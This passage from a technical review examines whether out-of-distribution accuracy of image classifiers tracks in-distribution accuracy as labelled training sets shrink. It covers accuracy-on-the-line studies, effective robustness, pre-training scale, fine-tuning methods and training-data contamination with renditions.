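Here Φ turns a probit back into an accuracy. In the example, a model with 80% ID and 70% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of +6.6 points, and one with 80% ID and 55% OOD accuracy has −8.4 points. If shrinking the training set only moves a model along the line, its effective robustness stays at zero.

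A transition would look quite different. If B's results serve as the trend, classifier A has an effective robustness of zero when trained on all the data and about −16 points when trained on a tenth of it. A shortfall that large would be hard to miss in a sweep with an R² of 0.99. If the probits of OOD accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.6 across models, for example, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical deviation from the trend of roughly 0.06, which is about 1.7 points for a model with 80% OOD accuracy.

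Positive effective robustness isn't always worth having. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a good classifier's answers with random guesses can move it above the line. In the example, guessing on about 18% of images would lower the 95% model to 80% ID accuracy and 73.7% OOD accuracy. That is ten points above the line, but worse on both tests than the original model. Some pre-trained models and generative classifiers also lie above the line, for better reasons than random guessing.

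### Why would there be a line at all?

Older theory gives little reason to expect a straight line when out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is plotted against in-distribution (ID) accuracy. It limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, given a measure of the distance between the two image distributions, but it allows any pattern within those limits. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line appears.

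Each example in their model is a point x in a space with d dimensions, and its label y is +1 or −1. The points of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with its centre at y·μ and a standard deviation of σ in every direction. In the OOD data, the centres move to y·μ′ and the spread becomes σ′, where

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The numbers α, β and γ are fixed, and Δ is a random direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its two accuracies satisfy

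probit(ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first equation measures how far apart the classes are along the direction θ, relative to their spread. The last term of the second equation measures how closely θ lines up with the random direction Δ. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is small. With d = 100,000, the value Miller and colleagues use in their simulation, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically around 0.003. Without this term, the second equation is a line with slope α/γ.

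This explains why the training-set size would not matter. A classifier fitted to fewer examples has a θ less well aligned with μ, which lowers both accuracies together. But the training data contain no information about Δ, so θ is unrelated to Δ whether n is 100 or 100,000. A limitation of the model is that its line has no intercept, so it can't produce a value of a such as −0.5.

The argument fails if θ and Δ are related. Miller and colleagues show this with an adversary who knows the classifier and chooses Δ to point against it. A shortcut feature could have a similar effect without an adversary. If training pushes θ towards the shortcut and the OOD data reverse it, the last term is no longer small. If the push is also stronger when n is small, models trained on less data drop below the line, which is a transition. Pre-training on data that resemble the OOD images can relate θ to Δ in a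 helpful way.

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also breaks down if the data cloud changes shape. Suppose the ID cloud is long in some directions and thin in others, and the OOD data add equal noise in every direction. A classifier that relies on the thin directions does well on ID data but loses the most accuracy on OOD data. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they added equal noise in every direction to the test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same shape as the variation in CIFAR-10, R² rose to 0.93.

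OOD accuracy may also fall faster because the outside test sets contain more hard images. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained groups of networks and scored each image by how uncertain the group's predictions were. The average score was 0.36 for the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.54 for CIFAR-10.2 and 0.64 for CINIC-10. Images with high scores accounted for most of the drop in OOD accuracy. If the outside test sets differ mainly in having more of the same kinds of hard images, and models trained on less data start to fail on hard images first, OOD accuracy would lose more points even if the models still relied on the same features. This would fit the CIFAR-10 results well, but Şimşek and colleagues did not vary the training set size.

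### Camelyon17 and other weak correlations

The line does not hold for every dataset. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.40. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model left R² at 0.39, so random variation between training runs does not explain the weak fit.

Stopping each run when ID validation accuracy peaked raised R² to 0.77, as did randomly altering the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining. Combining the altered colours with averaging over ten runs raised it to 0.95. However, all the models trained with altered colours had high ID accuracy, so that result covers only a narrow range of ID accuracy.

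Part of the scatter may come from having only ten slides in the test set, which could hide a relationship that a larger test would reveal. Miller and colleagues trained networks to tell airplanes from cats and tested them on 10,000 images that were all altered copies of a small set of originals. The models followed a clear line when there were a hundred or more originals per class, but not when there were only one or two.

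An unsuitable ID test set can also hide the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. The photographs in iWildCam-WILDS come from automatic wildlife cameras, which tend to shoot in bursts. The dataset's first version split each camera's photographs at random between training and ID testing, so near-identical pictures ended up in both. Fine-tuned models then had similar, high ID scores but very different OOD scores. When the WILDS team split the photographs by date instead, the fine-tuned models' ID and OOD scores followed a linear trend with an R² of 0.88. Camelyon17's overlapping patches create the same kind of leak, which may be another reason why ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy so poorly on that dataset.

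### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy when the two are weakly correlated, and a misleading one when they are inversely correlated. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images when the groups appear in their training proportions, but on none of the minority examples. It would still have higher ID accuracy than a classifier that ignored the background and was right 93% of the time in every group.

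Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, some epochs gave slightly higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy than others.

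These classifiers covered a narrow range of ID accuracy. To widen it, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. In several networks, OOD accuracy then rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and fell as ID accuracy increased further. They also found inverse patterns between ID and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, without the penalty.

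They also explain how earlier studies could have missed this. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the inverse pattern disappeared. The graph showed a vertical band of models with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy makes a similar selection. It discards models with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy, so the inverse pattern can't appear in its results.

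This is a serious objection to choosing models by ID accuracy. It is a weaker objection to the sweeps, because Teney and colleagues varied seeds, epochs and training methods but not the amount of data. They argue that more data would be unlikely to remove an inverse correlation, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias. That seems right about the bias, but how much a network relies on a biased feature could still change with the size of the training set.

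### An average can hide the failures

Even where a line fits well, it describes an average over the whole OOD test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched inside OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They trained 1,800 models to distinguish normal chest X-rays from those with any abnormal finding, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60, so the positive trend must come from the other 23%.

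The size of such subsets varied a lot between datasets. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower was about 40% of the images from Camelyon17's fifth hospital, but only 6% of PACS, whose OOD images are sketches of objects.

Because a search like this might find a negative correlation in any dataset, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two sets of models had no network designs in common. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had almost none, so the selected images are not just the hard ones. But they were chosen to show the effect, so the 77% is not an estimate of how many patients a shortcut would harm. The selected X-rays differed only modestly from the rest in their recorded diagnoses.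 For example, 68% of the subset had one category of lung-lining abnormality, compared with 61% overall.

A related criticism is that benchmarks on which in-distribution and OOD accuracy fall on a clean line may not test for shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcut features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show a line. On this view, the CIFAR-10 sweeps show only that small training sets do no extra harm to OOD accuracy when the shortcuts still work in the test data.

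Both of these criticisms concern differences between models. All 1,800 models in the X-ray study had the same training images, so the study can't show whether accuracy on the 55,000 selected images would rise or fall if the training set shrank.

### Noisy labels can make more data harmful

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of training data in a simulation with a linear classifier. When all the labels were correct, going from about 100 to 300 training examples raised both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. When some labels were wrong, going from about 180 to 360 raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. However, the OOD decline was only one or two percentage points, and OOD accuracy was around 50% throughout, no better than guessing.

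The explanation involves nuisance features, which are image properties unrelated to the class. To fit an example with a wrong label, a model has to use nuisance features peculiar to that example. If the share of wrong labels is constant, a larger training set contains more of them, so the model uses more nuisance features. This has little effect on ID accuracy, but if many of those features shift in an unfavourable direction in the OOD data, their small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the model uses more nuisance features.

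They also found the inverse correlation in image classifiers, where they varied the label noise instead of n. One test used handwritten digits whose colour served as a shortcut. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when 0% or 15% of the labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions at 20% and 25%. In another test, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region served as a shortcut to the class, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among networks that had memorised every wrong label, but positive among those whose training stopped earlier or whose parameters were more strongly limited. It was also positive when the labels were clean.

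In these experiments, the line reversed only when a shortcut, noisy labels and memorisation were all present. A 50% corruption rate is probably far higher than in most labelled datasets, and it is unclear how much the effect matters in practice at more ordinary rates.

### How far down do the sweeps go?

The smallest training sets in Miller and colleagues' sweeps had 1,000 images, or 100 per class in CIFAR-10 and about 16 for each of the 62 classes in FMoW-WILDS. Many medical datasets are smaller. Miller and colleagues also left models with less than 10% accuracy out of their main FMoW-WILDS graphs to reduce noise, and models trained on very few images are the most likely to score that low.

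Their airplane and cat experiment used even fewer photographs. They picked as few as two per class and made altered copies until they had 50,000 training images. Networks trained on these copies still followed a line fairly well, with an R² of 0.89, which suggests that ID accuracy remains informative about OOD accuracy even when a training set has almost no variety. However, they compared how tightly the models in each condition fit a line, and did not report whether the line for two photographs per class matched the line for the full data. The whole line could shift downwards, meaning lower OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy, without any loss of fit.

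Results for weak models on ImageNet are mixed. Miller and colleagues fitted a line to standard networks and then added much less accurate models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. These were close to the line on four OOD test sets, including a re-collected version of ImageNet, but further from it on three others, including ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in unusual poses and places. Extending a line from accurate models to weak ones is therefore risky when the shift is large.

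More recent work covers a wider range of shifts but not of training-set sizes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods of predicting OOD accuracy without OOD labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD test sets. One method builds on the line by measuring how often pairs of models agree on the new images, since agreement tends to follow a line where accuracy does. Most of the ten methods worked well on synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location. The models were all trained on full-sized training sets, so the benchmark can't show whether prediction gets harder as n falls.

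The two sides have mostly tested different things. Miller and colleagues varied the number of images on shifts where the linear trend already held, but did not do so on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues and the chest X-ray study found inverse correlations on harder shifts, but kept the number of images fixed. Varying the number of images on a dataset like Waterbirds would combine the two tests. A random subset of 1,000 Waterbirds images has about 12 waterbirds on land, and the experiment would show whether ID accuracy still predicts worst-group accuracy at that size.

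## Does pre-training protect a classifier that has few labelled images?

A team with 500 labelled images will usually fine-tune a pre-trained network rather than train one from scratch. This tends to raise both ID and OOD accuracy. It is less clear whether pre-training also keeps OOD accuracy from falling sooner than ID accuracy as the labelled set shrinks. In the few relevant measurements, the two fell roughly together, but the choice of pre-trained network sometimes affected OOD accuracy much more than ID accuracy.

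### Two training sets and two sweeps

A fine-tuned classifier has learned from two training sets, a pre-training set of m images and, as before, n labelled images for the task. Its in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depend on both numbers, so we write them as ID(m, n) and OOD(m, n).

Varying m at a fixed n measures how much a larger general dataset helps when a team's own labels stay the same, while measuring the effect of labelling fewer images requires varying n at a fixed m. The two experiments are easy to confuse because both vary "the amount of training data". If OOD accuracy rises by ten points when m grows from 1 million to 13 million, a hospital still doesn't know how accuracy will change when it cuts n from 5,000 scans to 500.

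"Protection" can also mean two things. A pre-trained network may have higher OOD accuracy than a network trained from scratch only because its ID accuracy is also higher. Or it may have positive effective robustness, meaning that its OOD accuracy is higher than would be expected from its ID accuracy. An ordinary held-out test can detect only the first benefit, because it measures ID accuracy alone.

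### Ten times as many pre-training images

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied m. They pre-trained a large ResNet on subsets of ImageNet-21k, the bigger version of ImageNet, with 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images. For each subset they tried five training lengths, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million parameter updates, giving 25 models. They then fine-tuned every model on the standard ImageNet training set, so n stayed at 1.28 million.

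The OOD test sets included re-collected ImageNet photographs, ObjectNet, artificially corrupted images and video frames. OOD error was 20–30% lower in relative terms at the largest corner of the grid than at the smallest, so an error of 50%, for example, would fall to 35–40%.

That comparison multiplies both the number of images and the number of updates by about ten, so the 20–30% can't be attributed to the extra images alone. With batches of 1,024 images, both models saw each of their training images roughly 90 times.

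The rest of the grid better separates the effect of more images from that of more updates. At a fixed training length, more images always helped. Training for 1.12 million updates gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000, unless the network had all 13 million images. Djolonga and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because 1.12 million updates on the smallest subset is about 900 passes. On subsets of JFT, a Google dataset of 300 million images, however, the longest training often helped, even with only 1 or 5 million images.

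Djolonga and colleagues say that larger datasets and models barely improved ImageNet accuracy but improved OOD accuracy disproportionately. The same pattern can occur when OOD accuracy and ImageNet accuracy follow a straight line on the probit scale. They did not report how far the models in their grid were from such a line. Across the 39 existing models they compared, most OOD scores added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy.

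Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned each of the same 39 models on 19 other tasks, with 1,000 labelled images per task. Average accuracy on these tasks had a correlation of 0.73 with average OOD accuracy on the ImageNet test sets, but the correlation was only 0.12 once they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the OOD scores. A model that learns well from 1,000 labels is therefore not much more likely to be robust than its ImageNet accuracy suggests.

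To find out what the extra pre-training images changed, the researchers pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's size, position and angle. With more pre-training images, accuracy varied less across all three. Among the sizes, accuracy improved most for small objects. This suggests that pre-training could help a team with few labels by preparing the network for positions and angles that the team's own images lack.

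### How small can the pre-training set be?

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used much smaller pre-training sets, down to 5,000 images. Their models had to name the animal species in iWildCam photographs, and the OOD photographs came from cameras absent in training. They scored models by F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and averaged it over species so that rare ones counted equally. *Accuracy on the Line* had already shown that on this task networks pre-trained on ImageNet follow a higher line than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pre-training set in several ways and checked whether the line moved.

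| Pre-training images | Effective robustness after fine-tuning on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 150,000, 100,000, 50,000 or 25,000 from ImageNet or iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Lower with fewer images, but at 25,000 still well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 from the same sources | About the same as training from scratch |
| 60,000 or 300,000 from ImageNet, with either four times the classes or four times the images per class | No difference |
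| About 600,000 of animals only, or of objects only | About the same |
| 150,000 from the image generator Stable Diffusion | About the same as 150,000 natural images |
| 1.2 million from Stable Diffusion | Slightly below natural images |
| Computer-drawn fractals | Well below natural images, but above training from scratch |

The 25,000 pre-training images are only about a fifth as many as the 129,809 photographs used for fine-tuning, so even a small pre-training set can help. Unlike the other sizes, the budgets of 60,000 and 300,000 images test how to split a fixed total between classes and images per class. Since the split made no difference, Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the number of pre-training images matters most. But the kind of image also matters, because natural-looking images worked much better than ten times as many fractals.

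The benefit of a larger pre-training set also levels off. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of CLIP, a network that learns by matching images with their captions. Some had learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, about 300 times the number of images in ImageNet. After fine-tuning, they fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

On other shifts, pre-training did not change the line. In the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, pre-trained networks and networks trained from scratch follow the same trend. Ramanujan and colleagues found the same for most pairs of styles in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and other pictures. They could not say which property of a shift determines whether pre-training helps. All of these experiments kept the labelled task images fixed, so they show that a modest pre-training set can raise the iWildCam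 line when n is about 130,000, but not what happens when n is 1,300.

### Shrinking the labelled set instead

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) adapted networks that others had pre-trained, using small labelled sets of different sizes from three datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled training images (n) | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|
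| ImageNet | About 1,000, 5,000 and 13,000 (1, 5 and 13 per class) | Five sets, including sketches, artworks and ObjectNet |
| iWildCam | 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 | 14,961 photographs from other cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 | 34,904 patches from the fourth hospital |

The fourth hospital is the easier of Camelyon17's two outside hospitals.

For the main comparison, Singh and colleagues froze each network and trained only a final classifier on its features. The networks below are all vision transformers of similar size, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. DINO and MSN are self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabelled images. "Zero-shot" CLIP uses no labelled task images and picks the class whose written description best fits the image. Each pair of numbers is ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, averaged over the three training-set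 sizes.

| Pre-training | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9% / 57.4% | 9.7% / 16.8% | 50.5% / 51.6% |
| CLIP | 50.8% / 27.5% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | – | 16.8% / 16.9% | 85.2% / 81.1% |
| ImageNet, with labels | – | 22.3% / 18.6% | 83.4% / 83.2% |
| ImageNet, MSN | 61.4% / 22.8% | 24.8% / 19.7% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| ImageNet, DINO | 56.7% / 22.0% | 27.4% / 19.8% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

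On ImageNet, CLIP did best zero-shot, without using the few labels. Using them to train a new classifier on CLIP's features cut out-of-distribution accuracy from 57.4% to 27.5% and also lowered in-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, however, the labels were essential because zero-shot CLIP did little better than guessing.

The Camelyon17 column also shows why choosing a pre-trained network by its ID accuracy is risky. DINO beat CLIP by 2.0 points on ID accuracy and by 7.0 points at the outside hospital. Pre-training with labels on ImageNet-21k gave better ID accuracy but worse OOD accuracy than pre-training with labels on the much smaller ImageNet, so a larger m did not guarantee robustness here.

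No network was best on every dataset. On Camelyon17, a smaller version of DINO beat the one in the table, and on iWildCam, a smaller MSN had better OOD accuracy than the larger one. The type of final classifier also affected accuracy. With the smaller MSN on Camelyon17, logistic regression reached 69.7% OOD accuracy, while a classifier that compares the directions of feature vectors reached 75.7%. That six-point difference is nearly as large as the spread between pre-training methods in the table.

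### Did OOD accuracy fall faster as labels ran out?

Some of Singh and colleagues' results bear on this question, although they did not set out to answer it. They fitted one curve per dataset to standard pre-trained networks as a baseline for measuring effective robustness. These networks had learned from labelled sets ranging from the smallest to the full training set. If OOD accuracy fell sooner than in-distribution accuracy as the number of labelled images shrank, the networks with few labels would lie below the others and the curve would fit poorly.

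On ImageNet and iWildCam the fit was good, with R² of 0.94 and 0.96 and average errors of less than two points. Shrinking the labelled set seems mostly to have moved these networks along a shared trend, as it did in the CIFAR-10 sweeps. This evidence is indirect, because each curve pools many networks over a wide range of accuracies, and a modest shortfall at the smallest training-set size could go unnoticed. The training method also changed with n on iWildCam, where the networks were kept frozen when labels were few but trained in full on the complete dataset.

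On Camelyon17, R² was only 0.50, so we can conclude little from the curve. In a separate, more useful experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's image network on both the full training set and the small ones.

| Labelled patches | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 302,436 (all) | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| 3,000 to 30,000 (average of three sizes) | 91.2% | 87.7% |

With fewer labels, ID accuracy fell by 8.3 points and OOD accuracy by 6.6. The network kept 83% of its ID gain over the 50% chance level and 85% of its OOD gain, so these results show no sign that OOD accuracy falls before ID accuracy.

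This result is encouraging for a hospital with few labels, but it has limitations. Averaging over three training-set sizes could hide a transition between 3,000 and 15,000 patches. The experiment also removed patches, probably without removing many slides, and it did not test on the fifth hospital, which is harder.

### Robustness methods that need plenty of labels

Researchers have developed ways of fine-tuning that are meant to preserve the robustness of a pre-trained network. Singh and colleagues tested several of them at each training-set size:

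- LP-FT trains the final layer first and then the whole network, so that a random final layer doesn't disrupt the pre-trained features.
- Model Soups averages the parameters of several fine-tuned networks.
- WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the network before and after fine-tuning.

In the study, a method counted as successful only if it raised OOD accuracy above that of a reference network (MSN) and gave positive effective robustness.

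On Camelyon17, methods that improved OOD accuracy with the full training set often did not help when there were few labels. A Model Soup of CLIP networks raised OOD accuracy by 9.5 points over the reference with the full set, but gave no improvement with 3,000 or 15,000 patches. LP-FT with CLIP gained 11.3 points with the full set and nothing with 15,000 patches. None of the methods Singh and colleagues applied to MSN raised OOD accuracy with 15,000 patches either.

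They report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the one method that succeeded at every size on all three datasets. For Camelyon17 that needs a qualification. WiSE-FT computes

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where θ₀ are the parameters before fine-tuning and θ₁ those after it. On Camelyon17 the successful setting was α = 1, which leaves only θ₁. In other words, there was no averaging, and the method that held up was ordinary fine-tuning of the whole CLIP network. With the usual α of 0.5, average OOD accuracy on the small training sets was 60.0%, compared with 87.7% at α = 1. Averaging with a network that can only guess is unlikely to help.

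On ImageNet, the pattern was almost the reverse. Most methods improved MSN when labels were few, but with the full training set Model Soups lowered MSN's OOD accuracy by 10.6 points, and WiSE-FT and LP-FT lowered it by less than one. A team therefore can't assume that a method's published result will hold for a larger or smaller training set. Singh and colleagues checked their results with only two runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

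### Effective robustness can fade during fine-tuning

The length of fine-tuning may matter as well as the number of labels. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested pre-trained networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through and then shrank. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely copy the original datasets' collection procedure, but some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions. Networks trained from scratch had little or no effective robustness at any point in training.

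Vanishing effective robustness does not mean falling OOD accuracy. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 uses the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale much like the probit:

logit(OOD) = 0.83 · logit(ID) − 0.47

Suppose a network partway through fine-tuning has 90% ID and 83% OOD accuracy. The trend predicts an OOD accuracy of about 79.5%, so the network's effective robustness is 3.5 points. If it finishes at 97% ID and 91.8% OOD accuracy, which is what the trend predicts, its effective robustness falls to zero. But its OOD accuracy has risen by almost nine points, so stopping early to keep the 3.5 points would be a mistake.

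Fine-tuning sometimes lowers OOD accuracy. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) report in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* that fine-tuning a large CLIP network on ImageNet for four epochs raised its ID accuracy from 76% to 83% but lowered its average OOD accuracy from 72% to 69%.

Forgetting what was learned in pre-training doesn't seem to explain the loss of robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested this by mixing ImageNet images into the training data while they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained network on CIFAR-10. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the extra images, but it was no more robust on CIFAR-10.1.

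The advantage of pre-training does not always fade during fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues followed networks through 12 passes of fine-tuning on iWildCam and saw no steady drift away from the pre-trained line, which lies well above the line for training from scratch.

Fine-tuning on a small labelled set may not preserve effective robustness. The network has less to learn from, which could limit how much it changes, but it can also make many passes through the set and fit it completely. In the closest test, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Networks fine-tuned on the 5,000 hardest images had higher peak effective robustness than those fine-tuned on 5,000 random ones, but lower in-distribution accuracy. The test compared kinds of images at only one training-set size, so how the peak depends on size remains unknown.

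### Were the test images really new to the network?

CLIP may score highly on sketches and paintings because its training data, hundreds of millions of web images, probably included many of them. These test images would then be out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet but not relative to CLIP's training data.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They found that at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet was 0.4%.

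They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had marked as natural, and compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They had also removed images of the wrong category from the test sets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
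| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were left out of training. The classifier that sorted the images isn't perfect, so some renditions probably remained among the "natural" images, and accuracy with none at all could be lower than 17.8%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied m from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the network trained only on natural images was around 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as a network trained on the same number of random LAION images. More natural images therefore did not close the gap, but a network that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

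This is a strong objection to treating CLIP's scores on sketches as evidence of generalization, but it doesn't apply to every shift. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard ResNet misclassifies), the network trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION. Renditions in the training data therefore don't explain the benefit on those shifts.

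Whether the network generalizes to sketches or has simply seen many of them matters little in practice to a team that wants to recognise sketches, but it matters a lot to a team whose images are rare on the web. Zero-shot CLIP's 51.6% accuracy on Camelyon17 fits the explanation that the network does well on kinds of images it has seen often, though captions that seldom describe tissue patches could also explain the low score.

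### Robustness without hundreds of millions of images

If the content of the training images matters this much, a smaller set with the right content might do as well as a larger one. Feuer and colleagues built JANuS, a collection of images for 100 ImageNet classes, and trained a ResNet-50 on it from scratch. The model's OOD score is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches.

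| Approximate n | Source of training images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | ImageNet-100 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| 240,000 | ImageNet-100 and OpenImages | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| 480,000 | ImageNet-100 and LAION | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.2 million | JANuS mixture | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| 2.4 million | JANuS and more images from Flickr | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| 1.2 million | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 95.6% | 50.5% |

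A model trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust on 100 everyday classes as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. High OOD accuracy therefore does not require web-scale pre-training, at least for these classes.

The JANuS rows of the table, read from the bottom up, look like a transition. Going from 1.2 million images to 240,000 lowers ID accuracy by 0.4 points and OOD accuracy by 14.4 points. But each step also removes whole sources of images. Some of those sources contain renditions, and two of the four OOD test sets consist of renditions. The last row suggests that the number of images is not enough by itself, although only about a tenth of those 1.2 million images belong to the 100 tested classes. Feuer and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best OOD score, which inflates the OOD figures. Separating the effect of the number of images from that of their variety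 would require an experiment that holds the sources fixed.

They also tested how much pre-training depends on having seen the task's own classes. A network trained from scratch reached 27.9% OOD accuracy, and pre-training on ImageNet raised that to 35.8%. With the 100 task classes removed from ImageNet, pre-training still gave about two thirds of that gain, reaching 33.1%. Even pre-training on a million fractal images raised OOD accuracy to 31.4%. ID accuracy rose in all three cases too, so the OOD gains may again follow the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

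OOD accuracy also depended on the architecture. A small vision transformer trained on the 120,000 images reached only 25.6%, compared with 42.4% for the ResNet. With so few images, adding parameters sometimes lowered OOD accuracy. The networks that do best after large-scale pre-training are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train from scratch.

### Newer networks

The pre-trained networks in the studies above date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably stronger. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with 7 billion parameters that was trained on images alone. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, it came within about a point of SigLIP 2, a leading network trained with captions, on six of eight scores for ImageNet and its variants. On artificially corrupted images DINOv3 was clearly better, with an error score of 19.6 against SigLIP 2's 30.0. Captions are evidently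 not necessary for high OOD accuracy. But the classifier was trained on the full ImageNet training set, so these scores are weak evidence about small n, and the objection about renditions may apply to both networks.

*Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) compares six ways of adapting CLIP at a smaller n, 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. ID accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 66.4%, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 54.7% to 57.8%, and accuracy on sketches from 33.0% to 36.5%. The two methods with the best ID accuracy were also the two best on both OOD test sets. The other four ranked less consistently, and one scored 0.1 points higher than another on ID accuracy but 1.7 points lower on sketches. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reports better few-label accuracy and robustness to distribution shift than an earlier CLIP adapter (a small trainable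 module added to a frozen network).

A team with few labels also has to decide how much of the network to retrain. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven strategies. Averaged over six training domains, OOD accuracy was lowest when only the final layer was trained (61%) and highest when the whole network was fine-tuned (73%). The other five strategies came close to full fine-tuning. Both ID and OOD accuracy declined slightly when training continued past convergence, probably because of ordinary overfitting.

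The choice of fine-tuning method can matter more when data is scarce. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapts DINOv3 to detect manipulated images, either by fine-tuning the whole network or by using LoRA, which restricts the changes in each layer to a small number of directions. On datasets the network was not trained on, full fine-tuning trailed LoRA by only 2.1 points of F1 when the training set was large and came from several sources. With a small training set, the gap was much larger. The paper attributes this to full fine-tuning overfitting to the particular manipulations in the training images, while LoRA preserves the general features from pre-training. Detecting manipulation relies on faint traces that differ between editing tools, so the effect may be weaker when a network has to recognise animals or tumours.

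## Is it the number of images or their variety that matters?

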